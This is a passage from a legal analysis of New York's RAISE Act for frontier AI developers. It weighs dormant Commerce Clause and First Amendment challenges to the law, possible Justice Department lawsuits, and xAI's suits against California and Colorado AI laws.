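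The groups had a majority on each of the last two questions and still lost, because only four justices agreed with them on both. Those four would have sent the case back to the lower court.

Four justices found the burden insufficient, and five disagreed. Industry accounts often get this wrong. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a paper for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports that a majority found the burden insufficient. So does Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group. Both therefore understate the support for the industry's position. Lower courts may still follow the four, under the rules for reading split decisions. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, thinks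 this leaves trial judges in a tricky position.

### Discrimination against out-of-state firms

The RAISE Act imposes the same duties, fees and fines on frontier developers wherever they are based. Most of the developers it covers are based outside New York, but that alone does not prove discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations in Maryland, even though the state had no oil producers of its own.

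In July 2025, the Second Circuit relied on *Exxon* in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*. Gun companies had challenged a New York law that makes them liable for knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through their sales and marketing. The law might in practice apply only to companies that trade across state lines, but the court found that this alone did not make it discriminatory.

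A month later the same court did find discrimination, in a case about New York's cannabis-shop licences. The state had given extra priority to applicants who had past cannabis convictions in New York, or whose relatives did, and two California-owned applicants sued. According to *Dormant Commerce Clause Limits New York's Cannabis Licensing* (Cooper and Cooper, 2025), the court ruled two to one that the scheme discriminated against outsiders. The amended RAISE Act gives New York companies no comparable advantage.

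The RAISE Act favours New York universities, since its exemption for academic research does not extend to out-of-state universities such as Stanford. A challenge on this ground would need an out-of-state university that trains models above the 10^26 threshold and competes with the exempt ones, and there may be none. Even a successful challenge would do little for commercial developers, because the court could strike out the exemption under the severability clause and leave the developers' duties in place.

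### Conduct outside New York

New York has previously lost a court dispute about regulating beyond its borders. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge in Manhattan blocked a state law against using computers to send minors sexual material harmful to them. *The Dormant Internet* recounts that the judge compared the internet to railways and highways, which need consistent rules, and called for federal regulation.

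The Second Circuit took a similar view of a Vermont law in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003). Someone in Connecticut who posted material online for other people in Connecticut could not keep Vermonters from seeing it, and so had to obey Vermont's law or risk prosecution. The court held that Vermont had projected its law onto the rest of the country, and that this was unconstitutional without any need to weigh the law's local benefits against its burden on commerce. It also thought courts would likely soon treat the internet as a subject that demands a single national rule.

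*Dean* relies heavily on the language in *Healy* that the Supreme Court has since narrowed. The technology has also changed, and websites can now usually tell which state a visitor is in and block or adapt their service accordingly, a practice called geofencing. In Mezzina's example of a suit over captions on CNN's online videos, California could answer that CNN was free to show captions only to Californians.

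A challenger in New York could still cite *Dean*, because the Second Circuit has not fully abandoned the older rule. In the gun case, two years after *Ross*, the court listed "extraterritorial control of commerce occurring entirely outside" the state as a ground for striking down a law. *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Badger, 2025) discusses how the doctrine has persisted since *Ross*.

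Litigants now dispute how much of the principle against extraterritorial laws survives, mostly in cases about drug prices. The Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law in 2025 because it controlled the price of sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026) that *Ross* had reaffirmed the principle. But Connecticut argued to the Second Circuit in *Healthcare Distribution Alliance v. Boughton* (2026) that extraterritorial laws are invalid only if they discriminate. New York's AI law sets no prices, so a ruling either way in the drug-price cases might not determine whether it is constitutional.

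#### How far the scope clause reaches

Under section 1425, the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Second Circuit gave weight to similar wording in the gun case. The companies complained that New York could punish businesses with no sales in the state, but the court pointed out that every duty had a New York connection, such as contributing to a dangerous condition there. Because the companies had challenged the whole gun law before anyone enforced it, they had to show that it was invalid in every application. They could not show this because they all shipped guns or ammunition into New York. On 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* (2026).

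A frontier developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers would face the same obstacle. But the decision did not rule out later challenges to particular applications of the law, and the RAISE Act regulates a good deal of conduct outside New York.

Suppose a large San Francisco developer promises in its framework that two employees must approve any copying of its model weights. A manager in San Francisco then lets one employee do it alone. If New Yorkers use the model, New York can fine the company, even though the violation happened in California. The company would also have to tell New York about a critical safety incident that occurred during internal use of the model at its own offices.

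Mezzina compares California's Proposition 12, which banned the sale of certain pork within the state, with a hypothetical ban on raising pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reached California. He thinks the hypothetical ban would raise serious constitutional questions because it would directly regulate farms in Iowa. New York's law looks more like that ban than like Proposition 12, because it mostly imposes duties on the companies behind AI models, wherever they are, rather than forbidding the sale of certain models in New York.

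New York has good answers, though. The developer chose to offer the model in the state and wrote the promise it broke. The Second Circuit's test for extraterritorial control is whether a law requires commerce elsewhere to be conducted "at the regulating state's direction". New York directs a company to have, publish and follow a safety plan, but lets the company decide most of its content.

The dangers also cross state lines. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court cited an old rule that a state may prosecute outsiders for acts elsewhere only if those acts are meant to cause harm inside the state and do cause it. Arnold & Porter infer that a law's reach may depend on how serious the local consequences are. Lax security at a developer in San Francisco could contribute to an attack in New York, so New York has a much stronger interest in that security than in, say, how the developer treats its office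 staff.

The law does not cover a model that its developer trains and uses only in California, however dangerous the model is. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also avoid the law by blocking users in New York and keeping any New York staff from working on the model.

William Jay, another lawyer interviewed by a16z, objects to laws that make companies file paperwork with one state before they may release a model anywhere. The amended law's registration rule is narrower, since a large developer that has not registered can still operate outside New York.

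The timing of transparency reports is less clear. Suppose a company releases a model in California in March and in New York in June. The law requires a report before or at deployment, but does not specify deployment in New York. If that requirement is read together with section 1425, the duty should begin in June, when the law first applies to the model. A court that wanted to avoid a constitutional problem would have good reason to adopt that reading.

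### The case against the law

Perault and Ramaswamy published their paper on 2 September 2025, while the June text was waiting for Hochul's decision. They argued that the bill's costs would fall hardest on start-ups, which often have no general counsel or policy staff. As evidence that such rules favour large companies, they cited a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 per cent and large companies' by less than 5 per cent. They also warned that New York could stop the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

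The 2026 amendment removed much of the basis for those objections. Start-ups below the computing threshold have no obligations under the act, and smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks.

The paper's argument about open models still applies after the amendment. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot control where people run them. Even if it forbids use in New York and has no customers there, someone in Buffalo can download the model. Section 1425 covers any model deployed or operating in New York, whoever put it there. Arnold & Porter say a state law would be vulnerable in almost this situation, because the company cannot avoid the law by leaving the market.

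New York could argue for a narrower reading of the clause. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a court might hold that only the developer's own decision to offer a model in New York counts. The word "operating" is harder to read narrowly. A developer of open models that had really tried to stay out of New York would therefore have the strongest claim, but the natural remedy would be an exemption for that model. In *Dean*, the Second Circuit limited its order to the plaintiffs' own internet speech and did not block the whole Vermont law.

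Perault and Ramaswamy also point out that a company cannot publish a safety plan for New York alone, and that it cannot easily pass on costs when it gives a product away. The first point is right in practice, because a developer trains a model once for the whole country. But Texans can ignore a framework on a website, and the law does not require the company to offer them a different product. On the second point, Perault and Ramaswamy concede that judges might treat free access as just a preferred way of doing business, which *Ross* suggests the Constitution does not protect.

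#### The letter from Congress

Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York made similar complaints in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 February (Evans 2026). They asked him to include the New York law in the list of onerous state laws that the December order required. They wrote that the law imposes "mandatory annual audits, incident reporting, and broad liability provisions" and makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

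The claim about audits is wrong for the amended law, which requires a large developer to review its own framework every year but does not require it to hire an auditor. "Broad liability" is also an overstatement, since the law gives private parties no new right to sue.

The letter's sources may explain its mistakes. It cites a press release from Hochul's office for the law's requirements, but the release is dated 9 May 2025, a month before the legislature passed the bill. It links to the "A" print of the Assembly bill for the wording on the law's reach, but the legislature passed the "B" print. S. 8828 had been public for about six weeks when the two representatives wrote the letter.

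They quote the law as covering models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state", which is accurate except that the amended law has "operating" instead of "operated". But they treat the phrase as proof that New York is regulating the whole country, when it excludes models with no presence in New York.

#### What scholars have replied

Legal scholars had worked out much of the answer to these arguments before *Ross*, and the Supreme Court drew on their work. Donald Regan argued in the 1980s that dormant Commerce Clause cases are really about deliberate protectionism, and Gorsuch cited him repeatedly. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes wrote about state regulation of the internet in 2001, and Gorsuch borrowed their list of ordinary state laws that affect people elsewhere, such as libel, securities and franchise laws. If such effects were enough to make a law unconstitutional,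 much of ordinary state law could be struck down. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, stresses that the justices were unanimous on this point.

R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, however, argues that AI is tied to interstate commerce much more closely than pork is. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* suggests that the dormant Commerce Clause could invalidate state AI laws that Congress chose to leave in place.

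Courts have been stricter with state rules on trucks and trains, where a lack of uniformity can stop goods at the border. An Illinois rule, for example, forced truckers arriving from states with a different mudguard standard to spend hours changing their mudguards. An AI company can comply with New York's rules without changing anything when a user's request crosses a state line. If another state forbade a disclosure that New York required, the redaction clause would let the company leave that information out of its published documents.

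The Cato Institute (2026) acknowledges that *Ross* narrowed the doctrine and proposes a separate "obstruction doctrine" for laws that undermine a functioning union. Arnold & Porter, writing for an industry client, advised that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders.

### Weighing the burden on a Californian developer

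*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the two states' laws as overwhelmingly convergent, so a California company with $1 billion in annual revenue that already complies with SB 53 can reuse most of its work. The amounts below for this example company are assumptions, since New York has not had a year of enforcement from which to measure them. They include a share of the state office's running costs, assuming ten companies split a $5 million budget equally.

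| New York duty | Work beyond SB 53 | Assumed annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Lawyers check existing documents against New York's wording | $100,000 |
| Incident reports | Extra staff to meet a 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days | $600,000 |
| Summaries of internal risk | A second filing every three months | $40,000 |
| Disclosure statement | Ownership details, renewed every two years | $25,000 |
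| Office costs | One-tenth of the budget | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,265,000** |

The total is about 0.13 per cent of the company's revenue. In *Ross*, the farm groups alleged a 9.2 per cent increase in production costs and an industry-wide cost of at least $290 million. The percentages measure different things, but they are far enough apart that a developer would have to allege much higher costs to claim a comparable burden.

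A court in New York might never reach the balancing stage, because the Second Circuit first requires a challenger to show that a law burdens interstate commerce more than commerce within the state. A developer based in Manhattan would pay the same fee and meet the same deadline as one based elsewhere. If it had not already been complying with SB 53, it would spend more to comply than an out-of-state developer that had.

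If the court did weigh the law's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce, New York would begin with the legislature's findings. In S. 8828, the New York State Senate declared that some developers do not publish enough consistent information to protect the public, and that prompt incident reports let the government monitor emerging threats. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* adds that minimum standards relieve companies of the pressure to cut corners when their competitors do. Perault and Ramaswamy argue, however, that required procedures have not been shown to improve safety, and that paperwork may divert staff from more useful safety work.

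The company could also argue that New York's law adds little benefit to California's beyond notice up to 12 days earlier. That may be true, but the overlap also keeps the extra cost of complying with New York's law low. If the court counted the law's full benefit, it would also have to count the full cost of compliance.

If ten developers each spent $1,265,000 a year, the total would be $12.65 million. The law would break even if it reduced the annual chance of an incident costing New Yorkers $1 billion by about 1.3 percentage points. For a $10 billion incident, a reduction of 0.13 points would be enough. The law does not have to break even to survive, because the challenger must show that the burden is *clearly* excessive. Nobody has measured the reduction, and Gorsuch and Thomas would probably refuse to attempt the comparison. Barrett might be more willing, since her objection in *Ross*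 was to weighing money against moral judgments, and property damage can be measured in dollars.

To win, the company would need accounts that separate the costs of complying with New York's law from those of SB 53 and from safety work it would do anyway. It would also need evidence of harm to the wider market, such as delayed releases or higher prices in other states, and proof that it could not avoid the harm by leaving New York. To rebut the law's claimed benefits, it would need expert evidence that the reports do not help anyone prevent or contain an incident. Courts have occasionally accepted that kind of argument. Iowa banned 65-foot trailers for safety reasons, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban after finding no good evidence that they were more dangerous than the shorter trailers Iowa allowed.

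New York would want examples of reports that led someone to fix a problem or warn another developer. The state office's annual incident summaries don't begin until January 2028, so a suit filed in early 2027 would have to rely largely on predictions. That would hurt the challenger more than the state. In the gun case, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Pike claim because the companies had offered only general warnings of harm, without evidence of the law's economic costs and benefits.

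## Whether the disclosure duties violate the First Amendment

Most of the amended law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge in New York. The requirement that large developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable, because a judge could see those assessments as opinions that the state forces companies to express. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on this question for either New York's law or SB 53.

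The First Amendment claim matters because New York's law mostly requires disclosure, which the December order singles out. Unlike a claim that a law burdens interstate commerce, it can succeed even if the law costs companies very little, because forced speech is itself a constitutional injury.

The argument also creates a problem for the administration, however, because the First Amendment binds federal agencies as well as states. If New York cannot make developers publish their views of a model's dangers, neither can the FCC under the federal disclosure standard that the order envisions.

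### How strictly courts review forced disclosures

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result of a compelled-disclosure case often depends on which of three tests the judge applies. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. Under it, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which it rarely can.

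Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. Under the intermediate scrutiny test from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the state needs only a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to the state's interest, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test.

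*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder for states to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions available through the state. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice was about services the centres did not provide and partly because abortion is a controversial subject. It said it did not question factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

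Companies have since argued that a disclosure is "controversial" whenever people disagree about its subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that some courts have accepted this argument even when the disagreement is scientific, and have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods. A minority of judges would go further and limit *Zauderer* to laws that correct misleading advertising.

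### The Ninth Circuit's rulings on reports about risk

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been the most willing to treat a required report as a forced opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Elon Musk's X Corp. challenged a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. But it held that these reports made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", and it found that the reporting requirements probably failed strict scrutiny. California later accepted a permanent injunction against them, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act Impinges Free Speech*.

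*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to New York's AI law, because it concerned companies' assessments of their own products. California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court replied that confidentiality did not explain why the First Amendment should not apply to forcing businesses to write them.

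The same court drew a more useful distinction on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two Californian climate laws. One law makes large companies report greenhouse-gas emissions, and the court refused to block the part covering emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated those figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. But it held that reports on emissions by suppliers and customers were not commercial speech, and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny.

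The other law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk, probably failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

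This was a preliminary ruling by a divided panel, and WilmerHale expects further review. If it stands, laws that require companies to publish forecasts of harm, including SB 53, will be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest test of an AI transparency duty is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, filed three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also sued over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota.

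On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013 while the case continues. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the required training-data summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that under *Central Hudson* xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to.

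xAI appealed and asked for strict scrutiny. It argues that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify forced speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answers that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported no decision as of 28 November, and there appears to be none since. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused his part of the case.

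The climate ruling should help California, because Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow the court's earlier published decisions and AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their own products. If xAI still persuaded the courts to apply strict scrutiny, almost any disclosure law could be at risk, including the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean toward the state.

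A win for California would help New York less than it might seem, because AB 2013 requires a company to disclose what data it used to train a model, while New York also requires large developers to say how dangerous the model might be.

### The Second Circuit's approach

A challenge to the RAISE Act would normally start in a federal trial court in New York and go on appeal to the Second Circuit, which is not bound by Ninth Circuit decisions and has been friendlier to disclosure laws. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury. The court applied *Zauderer* even though Vermont wanted to reduce pollution rather than correct misleading advertising. It was concerned that a stricter test would endanger many long-standing reporting programmes, including those on releases of toxic substances.

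In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the Second Circuit upheld a rule that required chain restaurants to post calorie counts. The restaurants objected to having to tell customers that calories were the most important thing about a meal, though they did not dispute the numbers. An AI developer that objected to the disclosure duties because it thinks New York worries too much about catastrophes would be making a similar complaint.

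The Second Circuit has limited the disclosures that states can require. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), it blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state relied on consumer curiosity and did not claim that the milk was harmful. In *Safelite v. Jepsen* (2014), it applied intermediate scrutiny to a Connecticut law that made a car window repair company mention a competitor, because the disclosure was not about the company's own services. Neither case poses much of a threat to the RAISE Act, because New York is trying to prevent mass casualties and asks developers only about their own models.

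Trial judges in Manhattan have reached different results on social media laws. In 2023 Judge Andrew Carter blocked a New York law that required networks to publish a policy for handling complaints about "hateful conduct", as defined by the state. New York argued that the law regulated conduct, according to Legal Newsline, but Carter found that it compelled speech and was not narrowly tailored to preventing violence. On appeal in 2025, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court how to interpret the law before deciding whether it was constitutional.

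In August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires social media companies to disclose how they moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X had called the law's reporting provisions "a carbon copy" of the California provisions that the Ninth Circuit rejected. But Cronan found the required information factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to helping people make informed choices, The Jerusalem Post reported. He wrote that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" to the law, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026).

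Cronan's ruling does not bind other judges, but it is New York's best recent precedent. If a state can make X explain how it deals with hate speech, it can presumably make an AI company explain how it deals with cyberattacks.

### Which New York duties are most exposed

The duties below are ranked from most to least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The ranking is an estimate, since no judge has yet applied any of these tests to the amended law.

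| Duty | Likely test in New York | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model | *Zauderer* | Low |
| Confidential incident reports | *Zauderer* | Low |
| Ban on false statements | No protection for false advertising; possibly strict scrutiny for public debate | Low, with exceptions |
| Confidential summaries of internal risk | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Moderate |
| Published safety framework | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Moderate |
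| Published risk assessments | *Central Hudson*, possibly strict scrutiny | Highest |

#### Facts about the model

A release date, a list of supported languages and a description of intended uses are about as factual as a calorie count. New York also requires less than AB 2013, because companies do not have to disclose where their training data came from. A company would struggle to show that publishing this information is a burden, particularly when it can do so in a system card it already releases.

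#### Confidential reports to the state

New York could argue that a private report to a regulator is not public speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected a version of that argument in *NetChoice*, so the state would do better to rely on *Sorrell* and compare incident reports to reports of chemical spills. In an incident report, the developer mostly records what happened. It must also explain why the incident qualifies, which can mean judging whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". But the developer makes that judgment about its own model, and only the government reads it.

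The regular summaries of risk from internal use are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge because they concern future risks. Their confidentiality helps New York show that it has demanded no more than necessary, but the clause that exempts them from public-records requests contains a small drafting error. In the New York State Senate text, it cites section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably correct such an obvious error. The office may also share the reports with other government bodies, and those copies remain exempt.

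#### The framework and the published assessments

New York's best defence of the framework is that it asks a company to describe its own policies, which even the Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.* that a state could require. But a large developer must have a policy on all ten of the statute's topics, based on the state's definition of catastrophic risk, so even a company that considered such risks fanciful would have to write the document. It could still say there that it thinks the risks are remote, and it would choose its own thresholds. Companies had no such freedom with the glyphosate warning, because California required them to convey the state's view of the danger.

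The requirement to publish assessments is harder to defend. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, that outside testers tested it for ten days, and that the model could not give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The score and the length of testing are facts, but the conclusion about weapons is a prediction, and a challenger would compare it with the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected.

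New York would reply that the developer has already reached its conclusion under its own framework, and that the law only makes it summarize the result. This answer is good but incomplete, because the law also requires the framework that produces the assessment. The state could add that the conclusion is technical, and that the company does not have to say what it thinks of AI policy or how it should change its business. Customers also have reason to care about the conclusion, since a model that can carry out cyberattacks may endanger the firms that install it.

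Under the *Central Hudson* test, New York would also need evidence that publication makes people safer. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory reporting. No comparable figure exists for AI risk assessments. The legislature did find that existing disclosures are inconsistent, which helps answer the objection that New York could rely on voluntary disclosures.

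Strict scrutiny would put the law in much more danger, partly because of the law's design. A challenger could argue that New York should collect the assessments confidentially, as it does with assessments of internal use, rather than make companies publish them. The state would have to show why outside researchers and customers need to see them. If the state lost, the severability clause should allow a judge to strike the requirement to publish conclusions and keep the factual parts of the report.

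The RAISE Act lets companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details, which AB 2013 does not. This helps New York argue that the disclosure duties are narrowly tailored and not too burdensome. But redaction protects information, so it does little for a company that objects to being made to express an opinion.

The state office could worsen the problem through its power to consider new publication requirements. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues. A rule that made every developer grade its models on an official danger scale would go against both pieces of advice.

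#### The ban on false statements

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so New York can punish a developer that lies to customers about its safety testing. The state should also be able to punish false statements in the documents the RAISE Act requires.

The RAISE Act bans any materially false or misleading statement by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever the developer makes it. That could include a chief executive's newspaper article or testimony to Congress. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehoods as unprotected simply because they are false.

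The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer could therefore still be fined for an executive's sincere but unreasonable claim that a model was harmless. If the executive made that claim in a political argument about AI, a court would probably require more, such as proof that the executive knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. The court would likely exempt such political speech and leave the ban in force for marketing and official filings.

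## A Justice Department lawsuit: who could sue and when

Nobody appears to have sued over the RAISE Act or SB 53 as of early December 2026, although SB 53 has been in force since January. A large developer could sue New York's officials now, because the RAISE Act will soon cost it money and expose it to fines. The Justice Department would have more trouble suing in its own name, since the law imposes no duties on the federal government. It could get into court most easily by supporting a company's suit.

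A suit filed now would probably come too late to stop the law from taking effect on 1 January 2027, though a court could still strike it down later.

### How the task force chooses its cases

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a 9 January memo from Attorney General Pam Bondi, makes the Attorney General or a designee chair of the task force and the Associate Attorney General vice chair. The other members come from existing offices, including the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The memo mentions no separate staff or budget.

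The task force consults four White House advisers, who cover AI and cryptocurrency, science, economic policy and legal affairs, about which state laws to challenge. It can also choose targets from the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, which is long overdue. The December order doesn't require the task force to wait for the list, and the Justice Department has already acted twice without it. In April it joined xAI's suit against Colorado, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. In August it filed a brief in xAI's suit against Minnesota.

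It is unclear how much of this was the task force's work. The department's announcement about Colorado did not mention the task force and quoted the head of the Civil Rights Division, which is not on the memo's list of members. The Associate Attorney General signed the Minnesota brief, but he could have signed it without a task force.

The department appears never to have sued a state in its own name over an AI law. By contrast, its suits over tuition discounts for unauthorized immigrants have challenged more than two dozen state laws, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition*.

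### What the United States would have to show

Anyone who sues in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A future injury counts if it is close enough. A large developer would have little difficulty showing injury, since it must register, publish a framework and pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

The federal government has no such injury. It could argue that New York's law raises the price of the AI it buys, or slows American companies in a race with China. Both arguments depend on guesses about how developers will respond to a fairly small cost.

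The department would do better to claim an injury to federal sovereignty. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court recognised that the government suffers this kind of injury when someone violates its laws. But the department would need a federal law that New York is violating. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the department persuaded the Court to block most of the disputed parts of an Arizona immigration law because they conflicted with federal immigration statutes.

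The government also needs a right of action, which is legal permission to bring this type of claim. The Supreme Court held in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) that the Supremacy Clause does not provide one. Congress has not authorized the Attorney General to sue states over their AI laws, and the President cannot create that authority by executive order.

The department would therefore have to rely on the courts' traditional power to issue injunctions. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the government use that power against striking railway workers, partly to keep interstate commerce moving. That precedent would help with a Commerce Clause claim. A First Amendment claim would be harder, because the speech rights belong to the developers. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the government could not sue over police violations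 of residents' constitutional rights unless a statute authorized the suit. The Supreme Court took up a related question in 2021, after the department sued Texas over an abortion law, but dismissed the case without answering it.

If a company sued first, the department could avoid most of these problems. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), a party that joins an existing suit needs its own standing only if it wants something the original plaintiff did not ask for. The department could also file a statement of interest, a brief that lets it state its views to the court without becoming a party.

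One advantage of a suit in the federal government's own name is that the government can sue the state directly. The Constitution generally prevents companies from suing a state in federal court, so they sue the officials who enforce its laws. A developer that wanted to block the whole RAISE Act would need to sue both Attorney General Letitia James and the head of the Department of Financial Services, whose office can impose some civil penalties itself, according to EconoTimes.

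A Justice Department lawsuit could also produce a broader order than a developer's lawsuit. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts have generally limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need, so if xAI won one, New York could probably still enforce the law against OpenAI. The United States could argue, if it won, that it needed an order protecting every developer.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

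Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unintended unequal effects on protected groups as well as deliberate bias. Developers also had to disclose a system's discrimination risks and how they had trained it. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

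xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from treating people differently by race or sex without strong justification. The Justice Department asked to join on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day.

The equal-protection claim made it easy for the United States to join the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Domenico relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case if the Attorney General certifies that it is of general public importance. Weiser did not object.

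The government's own complaint makes only equal-protection arguments. The government argues first that the law "compels discrimination". On this argument, a lender that is liable whenever its software approves fewer applicants from one racial group will adjust the results by race to protect itself, so the state would be pushing it to discriminate. The government also argues that the law "authorizes discrimination" because it exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) presented the case as a fight against "woke DEI ideology".

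No court has ruled on either argument. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that liability for unequal effects might one day conflict with equal protection, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether they conflict.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the complaint also leaves out the effect on interstate commerce, even though that is the first legal ground in the December order. The department may have relied only on equal protection because that claim gave it a right to join the case. It has not yet used the order's main constitutional theory in a complaint against a state AI law.

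#### The pause and the replacement law

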